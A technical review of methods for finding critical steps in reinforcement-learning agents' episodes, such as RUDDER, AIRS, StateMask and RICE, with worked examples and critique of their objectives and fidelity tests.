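Adding a late step to the input should hardly change the prediction if that step only confirms a settled result, and RUDDER uses this to assign credit. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019) designed it to train agents whose rewards arrive late, not to explain their decisions. Delays make the part of a Q-value that comes from future rewards especially hard to estimate. RUDDER moves the reward to earlier steps, ideally so that this part becomes zero and the agent only has to average immediate rewards.

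To do this, RUDDER trains an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the return and then divides the prediction among the state-action pairs, as *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) summarises. If $x_t$ is the state-action pair at step $t$ and $g$ is the prediction from an episode's first steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$c_t = g(x_1,\dots,x_t) - g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

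The credits add up to the difference between the final prediction and the one made before the episode began.

To see what this achieves, suppose a half-trained agent in the key game from the first section takes the key in half of its episodes and always goes left. Without discounting, its average return is 9 with the key and 2 without it, so an accurate predictor starts each episode by predicting 5.5. The table follows one episode in which the agent takes the key and the lock works. It also shows the credits for an identical episode when the predictor has learned from a fully trained agent that always takes the key.

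| Latest event in the input | Prediction (half-trained agent) | Credit | Prediction (fully trained agent) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5.5 | – | 9 | – |
| Agent takes the key | 9 | +3.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Agent goes left | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Door opens | 11 | +2 | 11 | +2 |

For the half-trained agent, most of the credit goes to the hall, where the agent decides whether to take the key. For the fully trained agent, the hall gets no credit, because the agent always takes the key and doing so no longer changes the predicted reward. The key is still just as necessary, but a predictor can learn the importance of a choice only from recordings in which the choice varies. This limit also applies to EDGE and the other methods here, and it is most serious for consistent agents, which are often the well-trained ones.

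A step can also get credit when the agent affected nothing there. Suppose the lock's condition is fixed at the start and a lamp in the corridor shows whether it is jammed. When the lamp showed a working lock, the prediction would rise from 9 to 11, so the corridor step would get a credit of +2 even though the agent had only received information.

The experiments tested RUDDER as a training method. In an earlier version of the paper, *RUDDER* (2018), the method's learning time on an artificial task rose from 3,520 with a reward delay of 10 to 3,884 with a delay of 50. The learning time for Monte Carlo learning, which averages complete returns, rose from 10,921 to 73,243. Ordinary Q-learning took 66,141 with a delay of 10. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, thought the artificial tasks were well designed to highlight RUDDER's strength and recommended a stronger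 baseline for a fairer comparison.

Faster learning is evidence that the credits are useful, but they need not explain anything. *Episodic Return Decomposition* also describes a later method, IRCR, that divides the return equally among all the steps of an episode. An agent can train on these equal shares, but they don't distinguish any step from the others.

### AIRS and weights for a single episode

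Yu, Guo and colleagues argue in *AIRS* that EDGE's explanations are too general for debugging individual runs. One of their examples is an agent that alters malware step by step until a detector no longer recognises it. Knowing which steps matter on average may not show why a particular sample evaded the detector.

AIRS passes the states of an episode through a recurrent network, which outputs an embedding $x_t$ for each step. Two further networks, $\theta$ and $g$, each turn the embedding into a number, and the predicted final reward $r$ is

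$$r = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t) + b$$

The constant $b$ is the same for all episodes. The importance of step $t$ is the absolute value of $\theta(x_t)$, which depends on the episode. Before ranking the steps, AIRS discards those whose states correlate least with the final reward across the recordings. In the main experiments, it kept a continuous stretch covering half the episode.

Making the weights depend on the episode creates a new ambiguity, because doubling $\theta$ and halving $g$ at some steps changes the importance ranking but not the prediction. AIRS therefore has a penalty that encourages $\theta$ to behave like a fixed coefficient for small changes in the input. This discourages arbitrary rescaling, though perhaps not by much, because the penalty is multiplied by only one millionth in training. A step can also have a large $\theta$ but a $g$ near zero, so that it ranks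 as important but adds almost nothing to the prediction.

Yu and colleagues tested AIRS on driving, malware alteration, a strategy for cheating in cryptocurrency mining, and attacks that spread through a computer network. They replaced the agent's actions with random ones at the steps each method chose, and measured the ratio of the resulting change in reward to the change from randomly chosen steps. AIRS had the highest ratio in every application, but its advantage was sometimes small. In network attacks on a randomly connected network, its steps changed the reward by 1,539 on average and random steps by 1,444. When they replaced 30% of the steps in driving episodes, all the methods did worse than random selection. Yu and colleagues suggest that so many random actions end an episode early wherever they occur.

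The most practical result came from CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator for network attacks. AIRS marked a step in the middle of an episode in which the attacking agent had failed. Yu and colleagues replayed the episode with a random action at that step, and the agent took over the whole network, which showed that the original action mattered. In the original episode, the agent had kept attacking machines it already controlled. The researchers worked out that it did so because the reward didn't penalize time and rewarded attacks between machines the agent already owned. Fixing both mistakes raised the success rate from 89.3% to 99.7% on a chain of machines and from 80.5% to 92.5% on a randomly connected network.

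The importance scores don't show whether the agent's action was good or bad. In the mining application, Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS selected most often and replaced the agent's action in each with a random alternative. The average reward rose for two states and fell for the other three.

### The Deep State Identifier and masked video

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, removed the need to record actions. Their Deep State Identifier uses only video frames and returns. (They list policy parameters among EDGE's inputs, but EDGE does not use them.)

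The method trains two networks in alternation. A return predictor $G$ estimates the return $y$ from the frames $s$ of an episode. A detector $D$ gives each frame a score between 0 and 1, and multiplying the frames by their scores produces a masked video, $s \circ D(s)$. With $\ell$ as the prediction error, the detector minimises

$$\lambda_s\,\ell\big(G(s \circ D(s)),\,y\big) + \lambda_r\,\lVert D(s)\rVert_1 - \lambda_v\,\ell\big(G(s \circ (1-D(s))),\,y\big)$$

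The first term keeps enough frames to predict the return. The second adds up the scores, so it favours selecting few frames. The last term reverses the mask and favours a *large* prediction error on the frames that were not selected. The constants $\lambda_s$, $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_v$ set the balance between the terms.

Selecting frames that are enough to predict the return, and leaving out frames that don't help predict it, is not the same as selecting the frames that were important to the agent. For example, a single frame of an open door may be enough to predict success, so the first two terms could favour it over the frame where the agent picked up the key. The reversed mask counteracts this because the key frame would help predict the return if left out. But it also favours selecting every other frame that reveals the result, including late ones.

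Masked videos never occur in real play, so nobody can run the environment to find their true returns. Liu and colleagues therefore rely on the predictor to generalise to them. In one version, it correctly predicted 98.7% of results from complete episodes, 98.4% from the frames the detector selected and 55.6% from the remaining frames. The detector had clearly identified the frames that helped this predictor.

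They checked the selected frames against human labels in a grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. The labels marked the moments around picking up the key and opening doors as critical. The detector agreed with them with an F1 score of 80.3%, a measure that combines the share of its selections that were correct with the share of labelled moments it found. It could also tell similar-looking moments apart by what had happened earlier, giving an average score of 81 to opening an ordinary door while carrying the key and 67 to opening one without it.

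This success comes partly from the recordings, which Liu and colleagues collected from an optimal policy and a policy that explored at random. The choices therefore varied far more than they would in recordings of one competent agent. This variation avoids the problem of the key that the agent always takes, but the result describes the differences between the two policies' episodes as much as it describes either policy.

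In Pong, forcing random actions in the 30 highest-scoring states cut the agent's win rate by about 78 points, compared with 55 for randomly chosen frames. A detector trained on one agent did worse than random selection when used to attack others. For agents trained from different random seeds, it cut the win rate by 31 points, compared with 63 for random selection. The detector had evidently learned something specific to the agent it was trained on. Training it on recordings from several policies allowed it to find states that mattered to other agents and restored its advantage, with a drop of about 85 points.

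### Predicting a result and causing it

A step *predicts* the result if knowing what happened there changes the result one expects. Here, a step *causes* the result if a different action there would have changed the result or its probability. The ball passing the paddle in Pong predicts a loss, but no action at that moment can prevent it. In the key game, the trained agent's choice of whether to take the key decides whether the door can open, but it does not help predict the result in recordings where the agent always takes the key.

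Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2024), in *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates*, calculate a causal measure directly. The user names a condition $d$, such as winning, and the importance of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$P(d \mid s,a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(d \mid s,b)$$

Each $P$ is the probability that $d$ holds after a chosen number of further steps if the agent takes the given action and then follows its policy. The number of available actions is $n$. The formula has the same form as the replacement loss in the previous section, but uses the probability of an outcome instead of a return. If $d$ is the condition that the door is open in the key game, the hall scores 0.8 and the corridor scores 0, regardless of how the recordings look.

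The measure can assign importance differently from a predictor. In a game of Connect Four that the agent won, its third-to-last move scored 0.73 and its last move 0.16. A predictor could identify the win perfectly from the final board, but most alternatives to the last move would presumably also have led to a win within a few moves.

However, the method needs the agent's policy and the environment's exact transition probabilities, and the calculation becomes intractable for long episodes. Saulières and colleagues therefore work backwards in short stretches. They find the most important action near the end, turn the relevant features of the state where it occurred into a new condition, and look for the earlier action that did most to meet that condition. In their example, a man is no longer hungry because he ate, and he could eat because he had gone shopping. In some of their games, the new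 conditions soon became so specific that almost no action affected their probability, and the scores fell close to zero.

An observer who can run the agent but doesn't know these probabilities can estimate the effects by replacing the action at each step in turn and playing out the rest of the episode. Yu and colleagues timed this exhaustive search on 500 driving episodes. It took almost six days, while AIRS took 13 minutes, including training. StateMask avoids the search by training a network to choose the steps.

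## Finding critical steps by replacing actions at random

Replacing actions one step at a time is slow and misses steps that matter only in combination. StateMask trains a *mask network* that chooses many steps at once. If replacing the agent's actions at those steps with random ones doesn't reduce its reward, its choices there were probably not critical.

### The mask as a second agent

Cheng and colleagues freeze the target agent, so explaining it doesn't change it. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the mask network takes the same state and outputs a probability $m(s)$ of overriding the proposal. An override replaces the action with a different one drawn at random. Together, the two networks form a masked agent with the policy

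$$\pi(a \mid s) = (1-m(s))\,\bar\pi(a \mid s) + m(s)\,u(a \mid s)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the target agent's policy and $u$ is the random choice. The importance of a state is $1-m(s)$, the probability of keeping the agent's action.

A random action can change later states and rewards, so Cheng and colleagues treat the mask network as a separate reinforcement-learning agent with two actions, "keep" and "randomise". Its environment consists of the game, the frozen target agent and any opponents, whose policies also stay fixed. A step's importance can therefore depend on which opponents the target agent faced.

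In Pong, the mask can randomise the agent's actions for a few steps after the agent returns the ball, but it has to keep them when the ball comes back. In the key game, the target agent's expected return is 9 without discounting. Replacing its action in the hall makes it miss the key and reduces the return to 2. Replacing its action in the corridor makes it miss the coin and reduces the return to 7. Only one action is available at the door, so randomising there has no effect. The mask must therefore keep the agent's actions in the hall and the corridor to preserve the return of 9.

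The hall counts as critical here even though the agent always takes the key. The predictor in the previous section gave the hall no credit for the same agent because its recordings contained no episode without the key. The mask network produces episodes without the key during training.

Unlike the replacement loss, the mask replaces actions at many steps at once. In the open maze described earlier, an agent that turned at random everywhere would get lost, so the mask has to keep enough of the agent's original turns for it to get through.

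### Keeping the expected return the same

With $\eta$ for the expected return and $\theta$ for the mask network's weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lvert \eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) \rvert$$

A mask that never randomises solves this perfectly but doesn't explain anything. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a *sparsity constraint*, which requires the average probability of randomising to be at least a constant $c$. In the key game, a mask can satisfy $c = 1/3$ by randomising only at the door. With $c = 2/3$, it must also randomise in the corridor and lose 2 points. Whether the corridor counts as critical therefore depends partly on the observer's choice of $c$.

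The absolute value makes training harder. Cheng and colleagues looked for an update that could not widen the gap between the masked agent's return and the target. They worried that the obvious approach, which is to check in each round whether the masked agent earns too much or too little and train the mask network in the opposite direction, would make the return swing back and forth around the target without settling.

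Suppose the target agent earns 9 and the masked agent earns 7. The gap will not widen if the next masked agent earns between 7 and 11. Writing $\bar\eta$ for the target agent's return, the general condition is

$$\eta_{\text{old}} \;\le\; \eta_{\text{new}} \;\le\; 2\bar\eta - \eta_{\text{old}}$$

Nobody knows $\eta_{\text{new}}$ before running the new mask. The method therefore uses a *surrogate objective* $L(\theta)$, which estimates the new return from episodes played with the old mask. It comes from an earlier training algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, along with a bound on its error:

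$$\lvert \eta_{\text{new}} - L(\theta) \rvert \;\le\; C\,\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ measures how much the mask's decisions have changed in the state where they changed most, and $C$ is a constant. The estimate is reliable as long as each update is small. The problem to solve in each round is then

$$\max_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le 2\bar\eta - \eta_{\text{old}} - \delta,\quad \mathbb{E}[m(s)] \ge c,\quad \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] \le \delta$$

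where $\delta$ is a small number that limits the size of the update.

Cheng and colleagues solve it with a primal-dual method, which alternates between updating the mask network and updating a multiplier $\lambda$ that penalises overshooting:

1. Play 500 episodes with the target agent alone to estimate $\bar\eta$, and set $\lambda$ to 0.
2. Play episodes with the masked agent and record the states, the mask's decisions and the rewards.
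3. Estimate each decision's advantage, meaning how much more return it brings than the mask's average decision in that state.
4. Update the mask network. If $\lambda$ is below 1, make decisions with a positive advantage more likely, and if it is above 1, make them less likely. Add a bonus for randomising, with weight $w$, in place of the sparsity constraint.
5. Adjust $\lambda$, without letting it fall below 0, to reduce $\lambda\,(2\bar\eta - \eta_{\text{old}} - \delta - L(\theta))$. Return to step 2.

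The mask network is updated with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. While the masked agent's return is too low, the bracketed term in the last step is positive and $\lambda$ stays at 0. If the target agent's return is 9 and the masked agent's is 10, the term is about −2, so $\lambda$ grows. Once $\lambda$ passes 1, training starts to push the masked agent's return down.

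The proof behind this covers only masked agents whose return approaches the target from below. If a masked agent already earns 10 against a target of 9, the condition would require a new return of at least 10 and at most 8, which is impossible. The practical algorithm also replaces the limit on the largest change with looser limits. Even so, Cheng and colleagues report that the gap shrank steadily during training in all ten of their environments.

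### How well the masked agents did

To check the result, they compared the average discounted return over 500 episodes with and without the mask. The relative error is the difference as a percentage of the target agent's return.

| Environment | Target agent's return | Relative error | Weight $w$ on randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% | 0 |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% | 0 |
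| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% | 0.0001 |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% | 0.001 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% | 0 |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% | 0 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% | 0.00001 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% | 0 |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% | 0.001 |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% | 0.001 |

The mean error is 5.17%. The largest, 14.98%, is in DouDizhu, a card game in which one player competes against two others.

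In half of the environments the weight on randomising was zero, so training did not favour randomising a harmless step over keeping it. The average error was 3.3% in these environments and 7.1% in the others. The environments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but some of the low errors may come from masks that were not trained to randomise. Such a mask can still be useful. If the network starts out randomising about half the time, training would not stop it from doing so at harmless steps. But its importance scores at those steps would then partly reflect its initialisation.

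A low error therefore means little unless we also know what share of steps the mask randomised. Cheng and colleagues plot that share for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a larger weight could increase it.

Discounting can also make the error look smaller. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 point for each step that it keeps a pole balanced, up to 500. With the discount factor of 0.99, a perfect run has a return of 99.34, and a run in which the pole falls after 400 steps has a return of 98.2. That failure could therefore appear as an error of only about 1%, though the reported error of 0.00% suggests that the masked agent kept the pole up. Averaging can also hide differences in individual games. If the masked agent lost some games that the target agent won, and won the same number that the target agent lost, the error could still be zero.

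In the published examples, the steps that the masks kept mostly make sense. In Kick-And-Defend, the mask marked the shot as critical and the ball's flight as unimportant. In a StarCraft II game that the agent won, the critical steps were the early ones, when it built up its base and army. The final attack scored low because the enemy army was already gone and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without orders. A model that predicts the final reward might still have picked out the attack. In a Connect 4 game that a half-trained agent lost, the mask picked out the agent's second-to-last move, after which no final move could have prevented the loss.

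### When the mask picks the wrong steps

Suppose the key game has a second key in the corridor. Either key opens the door, picking one up carries no penalty, and the agent takes both. If the mask randomises one of the pickups, the agent still has a key and its expected return stays the same. If it randomises both, the door never opens and the return falls by 8.

The best mask therefore randomises exactly one pickup, but the objective does not favour either one. Which pickup is marked as critical and which as irrelevant may depend on the random start of the training run. The explanation would correctly show that the agent needs a key, but wrongly suggest that one key mattered more than the other.

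Something similar could happen in Pong if the agent has more time than it needs to move into position. It must move correctly at some of those steps, but many different sets of steps may work. An observer could train several masks and look for steps that only some of them keep. Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiments three times but reported averages, which would not show whether the masks kept different steps.

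The mask can also miss important steps. In the game with one key, suppose the agent habitually steps on a thorn in front of the door. The thorn takes away 2 points, and any other step would avoid it. Randomising the actions in the corridor loses the coin, worth 2 points, while randomising the step onto the thorn avoids losing 2. A mask that randomises both therefore leaves the expected return unchanged. It also comes closer to satisfying the sparsity constraint than a mask that keeps both, so training would favour it, and both the agent's good decision and its bad one would look unimportant.

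Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may overlook steps whose effects offset each other within an episode, and they leave this problem to future work. Effects can also offset each other across episodes, because the objective compares only average returns. In either case, there must be steps where a random action would do better than the agent's own. An optimal agent has no such steps, so the problem mainly affects flawed agents, whose mistakes people are especially likely to want explained.

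Randomising one step at a time would show that the coin and the thorn each matter, but it would fail with the two keys, because losing one pickup makes no difference while the other remains. Someone who wants to rely on a mask should therefore randomise the suspect steps both singly and together.

### RICE's simpler objective

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, removed the absolute value from the objective. They assume that in every state, a random action is on average no better than the target agent's own choice. The effect of a mask on the return is

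$$\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\,m(s)\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim u}\big[A^{\bar\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

where $A^{\bar\pi}(s,a)$ is the Q-value of the action minus the value of the state, both for the target agent. The outer average is over the states that the masked agent visits, with earlier states counting for more. If the inner average is never positive, the masked agent cannot earn more than the target agent. Keeping the two returns close then simply means making the masked agent's return as high as possible.

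The mask network can therefore train with ordinary PPO on the game's reward plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each randomised step. This requires neither a multiplier nor an estimate of the target agent's return. Training took about 17% less time than StateMask's on average over eight tasks, and the explanations scored about as well for fidelity.

The bonus affects what the scores mean. If randomising the corridor in the key game loses 2 points, the best mask always randomises it when $\alpha$ is above 2 and never does when $\alpha$ is below 2. A fully trained network would therefore give nearly every state a score close to 0 or 1. Scores in between would reflect how far training had progressed, and need not be proportional to how much return is at stake.

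The assumption is a larger problem. Cheng and colleagues defend it by arguing that a trained agent should perform much better than a random one. That is true of its overall return, but the assumption has to hold in *every* state. In the version of the key game with a broken lock, for example, replacing the agent's decision to take the key helps. In the mining test in the previous section, random actions also raised the average reward in two of the five states that AIRS selected most often.

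The supplement to StateMask had already tested almost the same objective, under the name PPOMask, on four sub-optimal agents. Three came from halfway through training, and the fourth was the weakest of three published agents. PPOMask preserved the return less well than StateMask in all four games. Its error was 3.9% in Pong, against 2.6% for StateMask, and 28.6% in Breakthrough, against 12.9%. Cheng and colleagues explained there that PPOMask had produced masked agents that performed better than the originals, which RICE's assumption rules out. PPOMask also had poor fidelity on these agents, because it could randomise the steps that had made them lose.

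RICE's agents were also imperfect, but its simpler objective did about as well as StateMask's. This may be because random actions rarely help in RICE's tasks, which include controlling the joints of simulated robots. The half-trained Breakthrough agent lost more games than it won, so a random move could more easily have improved on its choice. The simpler objective seems reasonable for an agent that rarely does worse than chance, but risky for finding out why a weak agent fails.

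### Using critical states to continue training

RICE mainly aims to improve agents whose training has stalled. StateMask had already restarted agents at their critical states and trained them further from there. RICE mixes these restarts with ordinary ones. In each round, with probability $p$, it plays an episode, finds the state with the highest importance and resets the simulator to it. Otherwise, the agent starts from the usual initial state. A probability of 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best.

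The agent also receives an exploration bonus from *random network distillation*. This method trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation is poor in unfamiliar states, so its error can serve as a reward for visiting them. The bonus fades as the states become familiar.

The table compares this procedure with alternatives on four security and driving tasks. Higher values are better in every row. "Random restarts" means the same procedure with restart states chosen at random from the agent's episodes.

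| Task | Before | PPO training continued | Critical states only | RICE | Random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 16.56 | 15.09 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −20.02 | −25.94 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 17.03 | 11.72 |
| Malware evasion (%) | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 57.5 | 48.6 |

The last column is the most informative about the explanations, because only the choice of restart states differs. Choosing them with the mask gave clearly better average results in all four tasks. The advantage was much smaller in the simulated robot tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, RICE reached 3,664 and random restarts reached 3,649, with standard deviations of 21 and 39.

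Restarting only from critical states made the driving and network-defence agents worse. A separate experiment with the malware agent illustrates why. The original agent evaded the detector in 33.8% of runs. After training only from critical states, it succeeded in 50.8% of runs that began at critical states, but in just 36.2% of runs that began normally. It had switched to relying on a change to the file's timestamp. With mixed restarts, the agent succeeded in 58.4% of runs that began normally, and adding the exploration bonus raised this to 68.2%.

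These gains don't prove that the chosen states decided the original results. A state can be a good place to practise because the agent rarely reaches it, whatever its effect on past episodes. A critical state can also be a poor place to practise. As Cheng and colleagues note in RICE, the agent may already take the best action there, so restarting from it teaches the agent little. RICE also helps least when the agent has hardly learned anything. In Mountain Car, where the agent stayed trapped near its starting point, RICE's restarts added nothing useful beyond the exploration bonus.

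Their theoretical argument for the restarts also has a gap. They claim that picking states by importance is equivalent to sampling them from a better policy than the agent's, but the proof uses weights that depend on both the state and the action. The mask network receives only the state, and weighting states alone doesn't change which actions a policy takes in them.

The mask also exposed a fault in the malware task. The agent applied the same file-compression step several times in a row and received a similar reward each time, but the mask rated only the first application as important. Cheng and colleagues found that the environment compared each new detection score with the original file's score, so a useless repetition could earn the same reward again. They made the reward depend on the latest change and tripled its size. A newly trained agent then evaded detection in 72.0% of runs, up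 from 42.2%. Retraining with RICE on the faulty reward had reached only 57.5%.

### Masks for teams of agents

When several agents act together, StateMask can train a separate mask for each one while the others play normally. If two defenders guard a goal and either could stop the ball alone, each mask would learn to randomize its own defender's actions, and both defenders would look unimportant.

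In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) freeze a whole team of agents and give each member its own masking agent. Their method, EMAI, trains the masking agents together to preserve the team's expected return, as in StateMask, and gives them a small reward for every member whose action they randomise. It produces a score for each team member at each step. Chen and colleagues hope these scores can reveal "lazy" agents that contribute little and teams that depend too heavily on one member.

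During training, a central critic combines the masking agents' individual values into an estimate for the team. It uses only non-negative weights, so the actions that each masking agent values most also maximize the team estimate. After training, each masking agent can decide from its own member's observations. Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks and report fidelity 11% to 118% higher than that of the methods they compared it with.

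Because EMAI is trained jointly, it can avoid treating both defenders as unimportant, since randomising both would let the ball in. But it may keep either one, just as StateMask may keep either key. Whether it is safe to randomise one defender also depends on whether the other still plays properly. A critic with non-negative weights can't represent this dependence exactly, because in a given situation it has to rank randomising a defender against not randomising it in the same way whatever happens to the other.

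Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, go further and train the agents and their masks at the same time. Each agent shares the states in which its mask randomised its action, and the others use this information to decide where to explore. There is no finished target agent in this design. The mask helps shape the policy, so the method explains an agent that would have turned out differently without it. (The survey by Cheng and colleagues also describes StateMask's mask as training in parallel with the agent's policy, but StateMask keeps that policy fixed.)

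The main formula for training MAGIC-MASK's masks does not include reward. It pulls the average mask output towards 0.5, which a network could achieve by outputting 0.5 in every state. The described training procedure also includes terms for preserving reward and limiting changes to the policy, but according to the appendix, the experiments did not use the policy-change term directly as a loss.

The reported results also call for caution. Maliha and Hougen say that a larger fall in reward after randomising the chosen steps indicates a better explanation, but they describe their method's 15% fall as the "smallest degradation", although StateMask's was 12%. For each of the older methods, the reported policy shift is identical in all four environments. Maliha and Hougen also compare the agents' final rewards, which measure how well the agents learned, not whether the explanations are correct.

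### Where random actions are possible

Training a mask requires many episodes in which random actions replace some of the agent's own. StateMask used 20 million training steps for each of the two robot games and 80 million for StarCraft II. For the driving task, training took about 25 hours with RICE and about 31 with StateMask. Once trained, the mask needs only an episode's states to score them, so it can explain recorded episodes without rerunning the environment.

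A real car or power plant can't spend millions of steps acting at random. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that developers of such agents usually build a simulator for training, and could train the mask in it too. The mask would then show which steps matter in the simulator. If the simulated brakes were better than the real ones, the mask might randomise steps that would be critical on the road.

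RICE must also return the agent to a chosen state, which it does in its experiments by resetting the simulator. Outside a simulator, repeating the same actions may not lead to the same state. For that case, RICE suggests training an agent to reach the critical state through a series of intermediate goals.

Another option would be to draw the replacements only from actions known to be safe. A car could choose at random among several gentle speeds, for example, but never steer off the road. This would reduce the danger, but the mask would show only which steps matter when the agent chooses among safe actions. It would miss steps where safety depends on the agent's choice. If every permitted alternative avoids a pedestrian, swerving around that pedestrian will look unimportant.

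## How claims about critical steps are tested

Most games have no list of critical steps to check an explanation against, so researchers usually test the explanation by replacing the agent's actions at the steps it marks as critical and measuring how much the reward changes. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes this as the common way to measure fidelity in reinforcement learning. It also describes the reverse test, in which researchers replace the actions at the unmarked steps and expect the reward to stay about the same. StateMask's relative error is an example of the reverse test.

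### The replay test

Guo and colleagues pointed out that one can't simply edit an action in a recorded episode, because a different action would have led to different states afterwards. They therefore run the game again:

1. Rank the steps of a recorded episode of length $T$ by importance and take the top $K$.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of steps among them, and call its length $l$.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
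4. Take random actions until the run ends.
5. Let the agent finish the game, and record the difference $d$ between the new final reward and the original one.

If $d_{\max}$ is the largest change possible in the game, the fidelity score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T} - \log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}}$$

A lower score is better because it means a short run of random actions caused a large change. Suppose one method picks out 10 steps of a 100-step episode, and randomising them causes half the maximum change. Its score is log 0.1 − log 0.5, or −1.61. If another method picks out 20 steps and randomising them causes the maximum change, its score is log 0.2 − log 1, which is also −1.61. Halving the length of the run lowers the score as much as doubling its effect does. Someone who wants to know which part of the game decided the result may well prefer the 20 steps.

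The StateMask paper uses the same test but treats a higher score as better. Cheng and colleagues explain in the supplement that they reversed the sign, so their formula is log(|d|/d_max) − log(l/T) and both methods in the example would score +1.61. On this test, EDGE scored best in all three games in its main evaluation, and StateMask scored best in all ten of its environments.

Because the test uses the absolute value, a rise in reward counts as much as a fall. This makes sense for a lost game, where the critical step may be the one at which a different action would have saved the agent. But it also means that chance can make a step seem critical. In the lucky episode of the key game, the agent's total was 11. If the agent replays the episode with a random action in the corridor, it loses the coin, and the lock may also jam this time. The total changes by 4 points on average. Replaying the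 episode without randomising anything would still change the total by 2 points on average, because the lock jams in one replay out of five. Half of the corridor's apparent effect therefore comes from the lock. Replays without random actions would measure this background change.

Games that end in a win or a loss cause another difficulty, because a single replay either flips the result or leaves it unchanged. If the result is unchanged, the formula contains the logarithm of zero. The published formulas include no rule for handling these zeros, so the average over many episodes depends on how researchers handle them.

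The test also covers only one continuous run of steps. In a Connect 4 game that the agent won, StateMask marked the agent's first move and its last two as important. The last two moves would form the longest run, so the test would not check the claim about the first. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing several runs.

Using the longest run can also distort comparisons between methods. Suppose each method selects 40 steps of a 100-step episode. A ranking by value may select a single block of 40, because neighbouring states have similar values. Even if randomising that block causes the maximum change, it scores only −0.92 on EDGE's scale, where lower is better. A method with scattered selections might have a longest run of 10 steps that causes half the maximum change when randomised. It would score −1.61, although 30 of its 40 steps went untested. Fixing the run length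 in advance would remove this problem. The main text of the StateMask paper mentions that option, but the procedure in its supplement uses the longest run.

### Attacking new games

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the critical steps were useful to an attacker. They explained 2,000 episodes that the agent won and found the 30 step numbers most often critical. They then forced the agent to act randomly at those step numbers in 500 new games. They reported that the win rate fell by 65.5 percentage points in Pong, 35.1 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 43.5 in Kick-And-Defend.

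EDGE caused the largest drop in win rate in each game, but its lead over the four methods it was compared with was clear only in Pong. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, steps chosen by a network with an attention layer cut the win rate by 33.9 points. The supplement by Guo and colleagues gives p-values for the comparisons, each based on three runs, and only one of the four for You-Shall-Not-Pass was below 0.05.

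The supplement also compares EDGE with a much simpler rule in Pong. The rule selects steps where the agent's most probable action is far more probable than its least probable one, so it needs the policy's probabilities but doesn't predict reward. With 10 steps, EDGE's attack cut the win rate by 61.9 points, compared with 50.3 for the simpler rule. With 30 steps, the reductions were 65.5 and 62.3 points, and the difference was not statistically significant.

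Neither the EDGE paper nor the StateMask paper reports the same attack at randomly chosen steps. The omission matters because Liu and colleagues found that random actions in 30 randomly chosen frames cut their own Pong agent's win rate by 55 points. Much of the damage may come from forcing 30 random actions, wherever they fall.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), which is not about reinforcement learning, shows how a random control helps. It tests ExIFFI, a method that ranks a model's input features, by altering the top $k$ features and comparing the effect with that of altering $k$ random features. With one feature, altering ExIFFI's choice had 23.8 times the effect of altering a random one. With 20 features, the ratio fell to 12.2, because a larger random selection is more likely to include relevant features.

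Cheng and colleagues repeated the attack in ten environments, this time randomising the actions at a fixed percentage of steps. At 10%, StateMask caused the largest drop in performance in all ten. In Breakthrough, randomising the steps it chose cut the win rate by 88.7 points, against 18.9 for the next best method. In Kick-And-Defend the difference was negligible, at 28.37 points against 28.33 for the lazy gap. At 30%, all four methods cut the StarCraft II agent's win rate by 97 points, so an attack that replaces that many actions can't show which explanation is better.

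### Two results for the same method

Both papers used EDGE's explanations to attack agents, and the results differ greatly in one game. The table gives the change in win rate in percentage points. Guo and colleagues padded their recordings of these games to 200 steps, so 20 steps is 10% of a recording.

| Game | Guo and colleagues, 20 steps | Guo and colleagues, 30 steps | Cheng and colleagues, 10% | Cheng and colleagues, 30% |
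|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −64.00 | −65.47 | −63.04 | −71.07 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −29.33 | −35.13 | −2.64 | −11.68 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −33.40 | −43.47 | −10.46 | −37.25 |

The main tables of the two papers give −35.13 and −2.64 for You-Shall-Not-Pass. The number of random actions explains part of the gap, since 30 steps is 15% of a padded recording, but it can't be the main reason. The drop in EDGE's own paper is still 29 points with 20 random steps, while the drop in the StateMask paper is only 12 points even when the attack randomises 30% of the steps.

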